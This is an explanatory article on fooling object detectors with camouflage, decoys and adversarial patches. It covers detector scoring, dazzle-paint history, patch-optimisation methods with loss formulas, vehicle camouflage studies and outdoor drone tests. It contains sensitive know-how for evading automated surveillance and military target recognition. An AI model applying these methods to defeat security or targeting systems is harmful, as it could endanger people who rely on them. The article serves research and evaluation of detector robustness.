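# Fooling machine vision with camouflage, decoys and adversarial patches

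## How camouflage aimed at people differs from camouflage aimed at machines

Camouflage is any colouring, covering or imitation that makes it harder for an observer to find an object or judge it correctly. For most of its history, the observer was a person. Cameras on drones, vehicles and buildings now also feed software that automatically detects people and vehicles. The military version, which finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data, is called automatic target recognition. People try to defeat such software with paint, printed patterns and decoys, much as they did with lookouts and gunners. But the software responds to different things in an image than a person does, so a pattern that fools one may have no effect on the other.

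The usual program for this work is an object detector, which draws a box around each thing it finds in an image and gives the box a label and a score.

### From image to alarm

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of fast object detectors. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how an early member, YOLOv2, works. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original, so a 416-by-416-pixel image becomes a 13-by-13 grid of cells. Each cell produces five candidate boxes, for a total of 845. For each box, the network computes a position, a width, a height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object), and a class score for each kind of object in its training data, such as "person" or "car".

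Most of the 845 boxes are useless, and several may cover the same object. A clean-up step keeps the best box from each overlapping group, and a confidence threshold discards every box that scores below it. Each remaining box is a detection, and in a security system, detecting a person can set off an alarm.

Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with a hand-drawn box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a limit, typically 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects in the images that the detector finds.

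In a hypothetical example, a detector returns six boxes for a photograph of five trucks. The owner then repaints truck C, and its score halves.

| What the box covers | Score before | Score after repainting truck C |
|---|---|---|
| Truck A | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Truck B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Truck C | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| A shed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Truck D | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A hay bale | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Truck E | no box | no box |

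Before the repainting, a threshold of 0.6 leaves three boxes, all of them trucks, so precision is 100% and recall is 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 adds truck D and the shed, and both figures become 80%. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains that a lower threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision. After the repainting, a threshold of 0.4 misses truck C, and recall drops to 60%. If an operator lowered the threshold to 0.2, the system would detect truck C again, but it would also detect the hay bale.

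Average precision (AP) summarises accuracy over all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Here it can be calculated by adding the precision at each truck found in the list and dividing by five, which gives 0.76 before the repainting and 0.71 after. The repainted truck no longer triggers an alarm at one common threshold, but AP barely changes, so a report that gives only one of these results can make the same paint look powerful or useless.

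Detection scores also depend on how much a predicted box must overlap the true one. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024), a paper on radar images, reports average precision (AP) at an overlap threshold of 0.25 as well as 0.5, because some boxes that looked right to the eye failed at 0.5.

Detectors have improved a good deal since YOLOv2. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, updated September 2026) reviews the family up to YOLO27, whose larger models output a set of boxes directly and need no clean-up step. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs, the largest model reaches an AP of 60.4 out of 100, averaged over object classes and a range of overlap limits, and takes about 2.3 milliseconds per image. Experiments on YOLOv2 are therefore only weak evidence about the newest designs. A high COCO score is also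 no evidence that a detector resists deception because, as Thys and colleagues point out, ordinary test sets do not typically contain images made to mislead the model.

### Hiding, confusing and showing something false

Someone who wants to deceive an observer may want them to miss an object, or to notice it but misjudge something important, such as its type or course. The deceiver may also want the observer to see something that is not there, as when a wooden gun draws fire.

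British and American authorities put dazzle paint on ships in the First World War. It was meant to confuse submarine crews, since paint cannot reliably hide a ship at sea, where the light, weather and water keep changing. A crew had to aim its torpedo at the place where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived, so it had to estimate the ship's course and speed. Norman Wilkinson, the artist who ran the British naval camouflage unit, proposed bold contrasting shapes to spoil those estimates. According to Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, 4,000 merchant ships and over 400 warships were dazzled.

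It is very hard to tell from wartime losses whether dazzle paint helped. *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024) lists 1,523 Allied ships hit in 1916, 3,725 in 1917, when dazzle was introduced, and 1,649 in 1918. Submarine activity roughly tripled in 1917, and historians usually credit convoys for the fall in 1918. American officials often said that the enemy had sunk only 1% of their dazzled ships, but they gave no figure for ships without dazzle. The British found no clear evidence of any effect.

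In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to measure how well dazzle camouflage worked. Observers looked through a periscope at painted model ships and set a dial to the course they thought each ship was on. The 12 designs used shapes that shrink towards the bow, a false perspective that makes the bow seem to point further away from the observer than it does. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60° for these designs and almost none for plain grey or black ships, which suggested that dazzle was very effective.

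Meese and Strong, at Aston University, re-examined Blodgett's tables and removed 40 of the 288 readings. About half had wrong arithmetic or a missing entry, and the rest had errors over 90°, which often meant that the observer had confused bow and stern. A larger problem was that Blodgett had averaged the sizes of the errors and ignored their direction, which combined two separate effects. One was the twist that the designers wanted, which makes the bow seem to turn away from the observer. The other was what Aston University (2025) calls the "horizon effect", in which a distant ship often looks as if it is travelling along the horizon, whatever its real course.

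The effects of the horizon and the twist can be separated because they add up when a ship is approaching and oppose each other when it is heading away. The average error was 31.4° for approaching ships and 18.0° for departing ones, so the horizon accounts for about 25° (half the sum) and the twist for about 7° (half the difference).

Blodgett's results for the grey ships still looked odd, since the horizon effect ought to apply to them too. Blodgett had not recorded who viewed them or how often. Meese and Strong took photographs of the old models, edited the paint to grey, and showed both versions to 16 people. The horizon effect was 19.4° both with and without the dazzle, and the paint added a twist of about 3°. Lovell and colleagues had found much the same with a computer model of the liner *Mauretania*. Some patterns produced a small twist, but the horizon effect was larger and appeared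 even on a plain grey ship. Meese worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent of each other, though the 1919 readings are independent of both. Dazzle may still have made submariners' estimates more scattered, which would also spoil a shot, but nobody has tested that systematically.

Blodgett's main mistake was a poor comparison with unpainted ships, and researchers testing patches against detectors risk repeating it. A printed board held in front of a person covers part of the person, and that alone may lower the detector's score. A control patch, which is the same size but not optimised against the target model, serves the same purpose as a properly tested grey ship.

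The effect of dazzle also depends on what the observer is trying to work out. The paint can spoil an estimate of a ship's course, but a detector that outputs only a box labelled "ship" makes no such estimate.

### Unfamiliar objects, optimised patterns and decoys

A detector can fail because an object is out of distribution, meaning that it looks unlike anything in the training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares image classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they do well on naturally occurring images but fail on images that would hardly ever occur in the data. Using this weakness against a detector takes no knowledge of the model. Odd paint, or a frame that changes a vehicle's outline, might be enough, and the bold stripes on some Russian trucks in Ukraine may be an attempt to exploit it. The effect is hard to predict,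 and the detector's owner can counter it by adding photographs of the strange object to the training data.

An adversarial patch is a printable pattern that a computer has optimised to make a vision model err when the pattern appears in the scene. Adversarial camouflage extends the idea to a whole surface, such as a vehicle body or clothing. Designers search for the colours that cause the most errors in one or more particular models, but how much of the effect carries over to a different model or a real camera is an open question.

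A detector that labels an inflatable tank "tank" is working as it was trained to, because the decoy looks like a tank. A more accurate detector will, if anything, label a good decoy as a tank more reliably. Defending against decoys therefore requires another source of information, such as a different kind of sensor or a person who notices that the tank has not moved for a week.

It can be impossible to tell from a single photograph whether a detector failed because the object looked unfamiliar or because its pattern was optimised to fool the detector. In both cases, the photograph shows a strangely painted object with a low detection score or no bounding box. Only a comparison with an unoptimised control patch can show that the optimisation contributed anything.

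### Why people and machines fail on different images

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a small, calculated change causes a model to misclassify. The models were classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture and don't draw boxes around objects. On handwritten digits, changes too slight to stop people reading them brought the networks' accuracy down to zero. Random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits did far less harm, and the networks still got about half of them right.

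Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation for why changes too small for people to see can fool a machine, using a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each value slightly where the weight is positive and lower it slightly where the weight is negative. If the step is ε, the average size of a weight is *m* and there are *n* values, the sum rises by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Shifting each of them by 1/255 of its range, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, is invisible to people but moves the sum about 590 times as far as shifting one typical value across its entire range. Random noise raises the sum in some places and lowers it in others, so its effects mostly cancel out.

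Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though more complicated than this, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their method computes which direction of change in each pixel increases the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly that way. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the well-known result, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after an invisible change.

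The changes look like static, though they may not be meaningless. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes obtained from many different networks for the same picture reveals shapes that people can recognise, in one case a frog. At least part of what influences the networks is therefore something a person could in principle see, but it is hidden by noise specific to each network.

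Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, notes that the features that make an object stand out to a person do not carry over to AI systems, which rely on obscure features that depend mostly on the training data. A garish printed board may lower a detector's score but attract the attention of guards nearby. Schwegmann looks for the best compromise between the two observers, which implies being less effective against each.

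To compute these changes directly, an attacker needs access to the inside of the model, and researchers call such an attack white-box. A black-box attack works without that access. It often relies on transfer, in which a pattern succeeds against a model, or in a setting, that it wasn't optimised for. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that one altered image often fools several networks with different designs or training data. Patterns are usually less effective when transferred, however. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits made against it, but 40.9% of those made against a second network, which had trained partly on altered images.

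### From altered pixels to printed objects

An attacker standing in front of a camera controls the object but not the image file, so an invisible change to the file is little use. Small shifts in angle, distance or light also usually destroy the effect of an adversarial pattern. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with Expectation over Transformation, a method that optimises the pattern for its average effect across many random views, including such shifts.

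For a solid object it works roughly as follows. The program renders the object in a batch of random views, each with its own angle, distance and lighting. It measures the average probability the classifier gives the wrong label across the batch, adjusts the surface colours to raise that average, and repeats with some new views. In symbols, it searches for the altered surface *x′* that maximises the average of log P(wrong label | *t*(*x′*)) over random transformations *t*, minus a penalty for looking different from the original. For objects they meant to print, Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

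They 3D-printed a turtle this way and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and recognised it as a turtle in 2. A baseball optimised to pass for an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier labelled an unaltered turtle and baseball correctly every time. These were white-box results on a single classifier, but they showed that real cameras could not be relied on to remove the effect, as had been hoped. The more kinds of variation a pattern must survive, the larger and more visible the change has to be.

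In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a visible sticker instead of trying to hide the attack. They optimised the round sticker over random positions, sizes, rotations and background photographs so that it would work in scenes they had never seen. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed sticker lay beside the fruit. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective. They also tested a patch optimised on four networks against a fifth, as a black-box attack. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app they had not studied, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

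Brown and colleagues argued that a visible patch can be good enough, since many systems run with no person checking each image, and a passer-by may take the sticker for art. Their patch worked because a classifier must give a whole scene one label, and the sticker outweighed everything else in it. They expected a detector, which handles each part of an image separately, to put a box marked "toaster" around the sticker and still detect a banana beside it. In 2019, Thys and colleagues took on the different problem of making a detector miss an object in plain view, using a printed board for a person to hold.

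## Experiments on images: patches for people and patterns for vehicles

Before 2019, most attacks on detectors used stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same colours. People differ in build, clothing and posture, and have no fixed spot for a sticker. In a white-box attack on YOLOv2, Thys and colleagues looked for a single pattern, about 40 centimetres square, that would hide almost anyone who held it in front of their body.

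### Making the 2019 patch

Training a detector normally means adjusting the network's weights until its output fits the images. Thys and colleagues froze the weights and adjusted the image instead, or at least the part of it that the patch covered. The patch began as random pixels, and the program then repeated four steps:

1. Take a batch of photographs in which YOLOv2 has already found people, and paste the current patch in the middle of each person's box.
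2. Vary each copy at random, rotating it by up to 20 degrees and changing its size, brightness, contrast and noise, as in Expectation over Transformation.
3. Run the detector on the altered photographs and calculate a loss, a number that is lower when the patch works better.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and change the pixels slightly to reduce it.

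The loss has three parts:

L = αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj

L_nps, the non-printability score, is the sum of each pixel's distance from the nearest colour that an ordinary printer can produce. L_tv, the total variation, compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the side. It is the sum of √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²) over the patch, which is low for smooth colour transitions and high for speckle. Thys and colleagues set the weights of these two terms, α and β, by trial.

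L_obj, the term used for hiding, is the highest objectness score the detector gives any candidate box. One remaining box is enough to set off an alarm, so the program always works to lower the score of the strongest candidate, then moves on to whichever box scores highest next.

Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the class score for "person", and the product of the class and objectness scores. One patch made to lower the product came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that was not trained on the class "teddy bear". Lowering only the objectness score avoided this problem.

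### What the patch achieved

The patches were tested at a confidence threshold of 0.4 on photographs from Inria, a collection that mostly shows pedestrians at full length. A square of random noise served as the control.

| Pattern on each person | Recall | AP | People hidden, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random noise | 87.14% | 94.02% | 13 |
| Lowers class score only | 77.58% | 82.08% | 22 |
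| Lowers objectness × class score | 39.31% | 42.8% | 61 |
| Lowers objectness only | 26.46% | 25.53% | 74 |

Of every 100 people YOLOv2 had detected, a square of noise, used as the control, hid about 13 and the best patch hid about 74. The optimised design therefore accounts for roughly 61 of those 74. The patch aimed at the class score hid fewer than ten more people per 100 than noise did.

Thys and colleagues took YOLOv2's own boxes on the clean photographs as the correct answers, so it scores 100% in the top row even if it missed some people. Anyone it missed in those photographs wasn't counted. The results show how many existing detections a patch removes, which is a reasonable measure of suppressed alarms but not of the detector's accuracy.

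They also filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch. They thought the patch worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design that first proposes regions of the image and then labels each one.

### Covering a whole vehicle

A flat board suits a person who faces the camera, but a patch on a car door can't be seen from the front, looks very narrow at a steep angle, and may be hidden by another vehicle. *FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack; Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by optimising the paint over the whole body except the windows, tyres and lights.

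The experiment started with 12,500 pictures of a car from CARLA, a driving simulator that records the camera position for each picture. A program drew a 3D model of the car, wearing the current pattern, from the same position and put it in place of the original car. It then ran YOLOv3 on the result. The drawing software was differentiable, meaning that the program could calculate how changing the colour at any point on the car would change the final image. It could therefore trace the loss back through the detector and the drawing step to the colours of the pattern.

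The pattern had a large effect on four detectors that Wang and colleagues had not used to make it. YOLOv5 found the car in 92% of the test pictures without the pattern and 32% with it, and Faster R-CNN dropped from 86% to 34%. Lowering only the objectness score had worked best in 2019 but worked worst here. It fooled YOLOv5 in 46% of cases, compared with 83% for lowering only the class score, so the best loss function depends on the object and the model.

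A vehicle's camouflage has to work from every side, but different views can require opposite changes to the paint. A picture taken from the front might require a darker bonnet and one taken from above a lighter bonnet, so the two corrections would largely cancel out. In *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) identified these conflicts and reweighted the corrections from different angles to reconcile them. Distance causes another problem, because a faraway car fills few pixels and each picture yields corrections for only scattered points on its surface. The method in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) applies those corrections to neighbouring points as well.

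In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulator's car model with a cloud of soft coloured blobs that software builds from photographs. The usual version of this technique lets a blob's colour depend on the viewing angle, so optimisation could give the car a different pattern for each viewpoint, which no real paint job could reproduce. Lou and colleagues stored the surface colour separately from the light falling on it, which kept the pattern the same from every angle and let them vary the lighting.

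R-PGA also chooses views differently. Most earlier methods minimise the average loss over random views, so a pattern can score well while failing badly from a few directions. R-PGA more often picks the views in which the car is hardest to hide. It keeps a running difficulty score *s* for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and picks combinations with probability proportional to exp(*s*/τ), where τ sets how strongly it favours the hard ones.

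Lou and colleagues tested their pattern and eight others on pictures from CARLA, in six kinds of weather, at four distances and from camera angles ranging from level to directly overhead. They had optimised their own pattern against YOLOv3. The table gives AP for some of the patterns on YOLOv3 and two other models. One of these, PVT, is built on a transformer, a newer type of network.

| Paint on the car | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | PVT |
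|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Liang and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lou and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The R-PGA pattern cut the average AP across all six detectors from about 0.6 to 0.07. More surprisingly, FCA barely affected YOLOv3, the model Wang and colleagues had optimised it against. The two tests used different camera positions and measures, and Lou and colleagues had a rival method to promote. Even so, the gap suggests that a pattern's success in its designers' own pictures is a poor guide to how well it will work in someone else's.

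The comparison also lacks a car with a random paint job, so the table can't show how much of the drop, if any, comes simply from the car looking unfamiliar.

### Patterns that also look natural

Most of these patterns are garish, but Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tried to deceive detectors without attracting human attention. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, used an image generator to recolour vehicles in real photographs. One version copies the colours and textures immediately around the vehicle. The other copies a common feature of that type of scene, such as grass or water, so that the vehicle wouldn't need new paint every time it moved.

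They trained the generator in two stages. In the first, it learned to apply the chosen style while keeping the vehicle's light and dark areas, which preserve its visible shape. In the second, they added a loss that rewarded the generator when the detector classified the vehicle as background, and another that stopped the colours from drifting.

On ordinary photographs from COCO, Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 85.6 to 15.0 with the surroundings version and 16.6 with the scene version. On aerial photographs of New Zealand, it fell from 98.3 to 18.3 and 27.5 respectively. Fang and colleagues also asked people which of three methods best matched the area whose style it was copying. People chose the new method in 53.1% of cases for the surroundings version and 85.3% for the scene version. This is evidence of a good colour match, but the question did not test whether anyone would notice the vehicle.

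The edited photographs also fooled models that were not used in training. YOLOv8's AP on COCO fell from 90.7 to 39.0 with edits optimised against Faster R-CNN. Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, correctly judged whether a photograph contained a vehicle 87.5% of the time before the edits and 31.8% after. Ordinary camouflage may explain part of this effect, because a car coloured like the grass behind it is harder for any observer to find. Vehicles from the first training stage, which copy the style without attacking a detector, would make a good control, but the main comparisons don't include them.

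The method also edits one photograph at a time. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't model the vehicle's 3D shape, its materials or changes in viewpoint. Its output is a picture of a camouflaged car, which someone would still have to turn into a camouflage design for a real car.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, starts from colours that an army might use. The program scatters 256 points over a square and gives each one a colour from a fixed palette, such as "Forest Spring" or "Urban 1". Every pixel takes the colour of its nearest point, which produces angular patches like those of splinter camouflage. The program can move the points but can't change their colours, so it has only 512 coordinates to adjust. A pattern of the same size with no such restrictions, 256 by 256 pixels, has 196,608 colour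 values.

The controls are unusually good, because each optimised pattern has a reference with the same palette and the same number of points in random positions. YOLOv10 detected computer-generated people wearing the reference patterns with an AP of 0.59 to 0.70, depending on the palette, and those wearing the optimised patterns with an AP of 0.26 to 0.29. When the researchers instead optimised patterns as squares and pasted them onto people in photographs, AP was only 0.02 to 0.06 lower than with the references.

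The large effect appeared only when the pattern covered the clothes and the program had optimised it for that purpose. Patterns optimised as squares and then spread over clothing produced a drop of only 0.06 to 0.08, and clothing patterns cut down to squares did no better.

The patterns also needed the right colours. When the researchers kept the shapes but changed the palette, the patterns did about as well as the random references. Changing a single colour mattered less, shifting AP by up to about 0.17. An army therefore couldn't simply reprint a successful woodland pattern in desert colours. The Fraunhofer team has not yet tested the patterns on real cloth.

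### Transfer between detectors

An attacker seldom knows which detector is behind a camera, so a pattern's effect on models it wasn't optimised against matters more than its white-box score. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested six older designs, all optimised against YOLOv2, on simulated pedestrians seen from high cameras. The designs hid people from YOLOv2 in 40% to 69% of cases and from Faster R-CNN in 20% to 28%. Plain white, grey and noise patterns hid them from YOLOv2 in 13% to 17% of cases and from Faster R-CNN in about 6%, so a little of the optimised effect carried over to Faster R-CNN.

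Little of the patterns' effect on YOLOv2 carried over to newer YOLO models. The smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still found 92% to 98% of the people wearing the six older designs. Huang and colleagues' own pattern lowered that share to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10, but only to 92% on YOLOv12, where the best older design left it at 95%. Their results for Faster R-CNN are hard to reconcile. Their YOLOv2 pattern had a 79% success rate on that model in one comparison, but patterns made with YOLO models had success rates of 30% or less in another.

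Patches designed for image classifiers have little effect on detectors either. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered YOLOv9's AP from 51.87 to 47.49 and YOLOv11's from 45.66 to 41.51. Adding natural image noise lowered YOLOv11's AP to 25.54, but the paper's table has no result for noise alone, so the noise might have caused most of that drop.

Patterns optimised against newer models transfer better. The Fraunhofer clothing patterns, all made with one version of YOLOv10, reduced AP by about 0.37 on average across the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 models. The drop ranged from 0.18 on a large YOLOv9 to 0.51 on a small YOLOv10. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports strong transfer between YOLO versions, and in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN.

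How well a pattern works against other detectors can depend more on which model it was optimised against than on how closely the models are related. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised clothing in military colours over a moving 3D body, as a drone might see it. The version optimised against Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that model in 93% of cases, from YOLOv8 in 66% and from YOLOv9 in 56%. The version optimised against YOLOv8 did no better on YOLOv8 itself, at 67%, and hid the wearer from YOLOv9 in only 14% of cases. When Yan and colleagues tiled the patch from the 2019 method over the clothes, it hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in just 2.7% of cases, so merely covering someone in a strange pattern evidently does little to fool that detector.

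Large models with broader training have been harder to fool so far. Lou and colleagues tested their car pattern on two of them, DINO and GLIP. AP fell from 0.90 to 0.74 on DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 on GLIP, much less than on the six ordinary detectors. None of these experiments used a YOLO model newer than YOLOv12, so the patterns' effect on YOLO27 is unknown.

### What a score on images measures

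Tests on images are good at isolating the effect of a patch, because researchers can run a detector on the same photograph with an optimised patch, a control patch and no patch. They can repeat this thousands of times on a dozen models, which is enough to establish that a weakness exists and how far it extends to other models. But researchers usually add the pattern digitally to a finished photograph or render the whole scene. The results account for ink, cloth, weather and lens only as far as someone has simulated them, so a high success rate can't show that a printed pattern would work.

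The score can also make a patch look more effective than it is. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures in which a patch pushes AP almost to zero although every person still has a box. In some, the patch breaks one good box into several small ones, and in others it shrinks the box to the person's upper body. If no box overlaps the correct one by at least half, the usual scoring records a missed person and one or more false alarms, but a self-driving car would probably still brake.

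Cao and colleagues propose a stricter test for each person, in which an attack succeeds only if no box touches that person. By this measure, their own patch succeeded in at most 52% of images against models not used to train it. But the measure is lenient for groups, because an image with ten people counts as a success even if only one of them goes undetected.

The effect of the overlap rule depends on the detector. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the older patches did almost equally well against YOLOv2 whether the rule required an overlap of 0.1 or 0.5, so the detector had missed most of those people entirely. But Yan and colleagues found that an older clothing pattern's success rate against Faster R-CNN was 12% at an overlap of 0.1 and 62% at 0.5, so in about half of all cases the detector had found the person but drawn the box badly.

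## Tests with printed patterns outdoors

An optimised pattern starts as a file of exact colour values, but the printer, daylight and the camera lens each alter it before it reaches a detector outdoors.

### What the camera receives

Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared each colour with the intended one. The median error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. The 2019 loss function penalised unprintable colours, but researchers usually calculate that penalty from a standard list of colours rather than from their own printer's output.

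Distance removes fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues designed decals for the tops of vehicles, 2 metres square and made of 256 by 256 coloured elements, to fool a drone looking almost straight down. The number of elements that share one pixel of the drone's image, measured along one side, is

ρ = R × g / s

where R is the number of elements along a side of the decal, g is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and s is the width of the decal. With R = 256, g = 5.6 cm and s = 2 m, ρ is about 7. The whole decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image, so the camera merges each block of roughly seven by seven elements into a single pixel. About 1,300 pixels have to stand in for 65,536 elements, and any finer detail averages out, however carefully the program chose it.

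With the camera in their simulation, one pixel covers 5.6 cm from a height of about 40 metres. The same decal would be about 71 pixels wide from 20 metres and 24 pixels wide from 60 metres. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 cm in 1/250 of a second, so an exposure of that length blurs the pattern across one more pixel. Viewed at 70 degrees from the vertical, a flat decal also looks only a third as deep as it does from directly above.

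Camera height and angle made a large difference in the simulation. One target, a segmentation model, labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. In near-vertical views, a decal defeated it in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres and in 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Over all heights, the decal succeeded in 29% of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and never beyond 60 degrees. Time of day mattered less, with success rates between 11% and 17%.

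### Cars in a street and a car park

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) pasted patches onto aircraft in overhead images. A patch one tenth as wide and as tall as the aircraft's bounding box cut YOLOv2's AP to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for random noise of the same size. They expected a printed patch to work about as well, but they hadn't made one. Shrestha and colleagues cite this work as evidence that patches weaken with distance, but the preprint reports no test of distance. It does show that a patch works less well at the wrong size. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank their large patch to half its intended width, its advantage over noise fell from 47 points of AP to 24.

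In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed patches for a white-box attack on a YOLOv3 car detector. They adapted their loss function from the 2019 person patch. One design was a sheet of about 119 by 84 cm for the roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. They filmed three cars in a side street and a car park. They shot the side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and the car park from a drone at 60 metres.

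In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) ran a similar digital experiment on the side street images and added a layout with strips on only two sides of the car. They also present outdoor results, but they credit these to Du and colleagues in the table, and the scores and frame counts match those in the 2021 paper. The two papers therefore report the same outdoor experiment, so the newer one does not independently confirm the older.

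Both papers use two measures of how far a patch lowers the detector's objectness score. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) applies to digital tests, where the same image exists with and without the patch. It is the average of (score before − score after) / score before across all detected cars. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reduction is 67%. Outdoors, nobody can film the same frame twice, so the objectness score ratio (OSR) is used instead. It is the average score in all frames with the patch divided by the average in all frames without it. If the average falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the OSR is 0.33. A strong patch has a high AORR and a low OSR.

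Woo and Lee's digital results for the side street include random patterns as controls. Without any patch, the detector's AP was 56.22.

| Position of the patch | AORR, optimised | AORR, random | AP, optimised | AP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98 | 20.01 |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46 | 27.28 |
| On two sides of the car | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85 | 39.65 |

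The strips around the car lowered the score most in the digital test, but the roof patch lowered it more outdoors. In the side street, the roof patch had an OSR between 0.197 and 0.343, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The strips had an OSR of 0.429 with a grey car and 0.748 with a white one. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work only when they lie in the right place relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two outdoor measurements of the strips, both in the same street.

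The roof patch was less consistent in the car park, where its OSR was 0.208 on a blue car, 0.509 on the grey one and 0.746 on the white one. Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally, so the effect of a printed one is unknown. In their digital images of the car park, random roof patches reduced the score by 51%. The printed, optimised patches reduced it by 49% on the grey car and 25% on the white one, so the optimisation may have added nothing on those two cars. The side street results are better evidence that optimisation helped, because the printed roof patches reduced the score by 66% to 80% there, compared with 29% for random patches in the digital tests.

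Both teams also tried adding simulated rain, snow and fog during optimisation, and both concluded that it didn't help. Woo and Lee's figures are mixed, however. Weather training weakened the roof patch as measured by AORR, which fell from 72.59% to 53.76%, but it also lowered the detector's AP from 5.98 to 4.10, which indicates a slightly stronger attack. The other two layouts showed the same conflict.

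### The desert test

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test on a property in the California desert. The researchers, mostly from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, fixed printed patches to a Jeep and laid others along its route. A drone filmed 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, and suggested that earlier work may have overstated the threat.

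The patches had worked in digital tests. On one model, a patch reduced mean AP from 0.71 to 0.14, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71. But recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so the patch mainly caused many false alarms and seldom hid the vehicle.

The two outdoor tests differed in almost every respect.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
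| What the patch was optimised to do | Lower the objectness score | Increase the detector's overall error |
| Images used for optimisation | The same street and car park | Other aerial and satellite images |
| Random changes during optimisation | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise | None, except resizing for one patch |
| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m |
| Sign of success | A lower average score | False boxes on the patch, or a missed vehicle |

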